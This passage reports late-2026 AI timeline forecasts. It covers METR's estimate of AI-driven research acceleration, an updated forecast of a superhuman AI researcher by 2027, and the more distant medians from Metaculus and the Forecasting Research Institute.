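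In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

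METR's estimate implies that AI speeds up research about 1.7-fold. By Davidson's formula, that requires AI to do at least 23% of the research tasks, close to the 20% that Crox's central scenario projected for the end of 2026. If the estimate is right, the feedback that Davidson added to Cotra's model has begun, several years earlier than in his typical simulation. But the estimate covers one company and is very rough, and the update came out quickly, with a warning that it might contain errors. Other measures are behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%.

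Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The founder of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, moved his date for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031. He still expects obstacles other than compute to slow progress: research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and governments.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Neither forecast uses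 a compute requirement, though individual participants may have one in mind.
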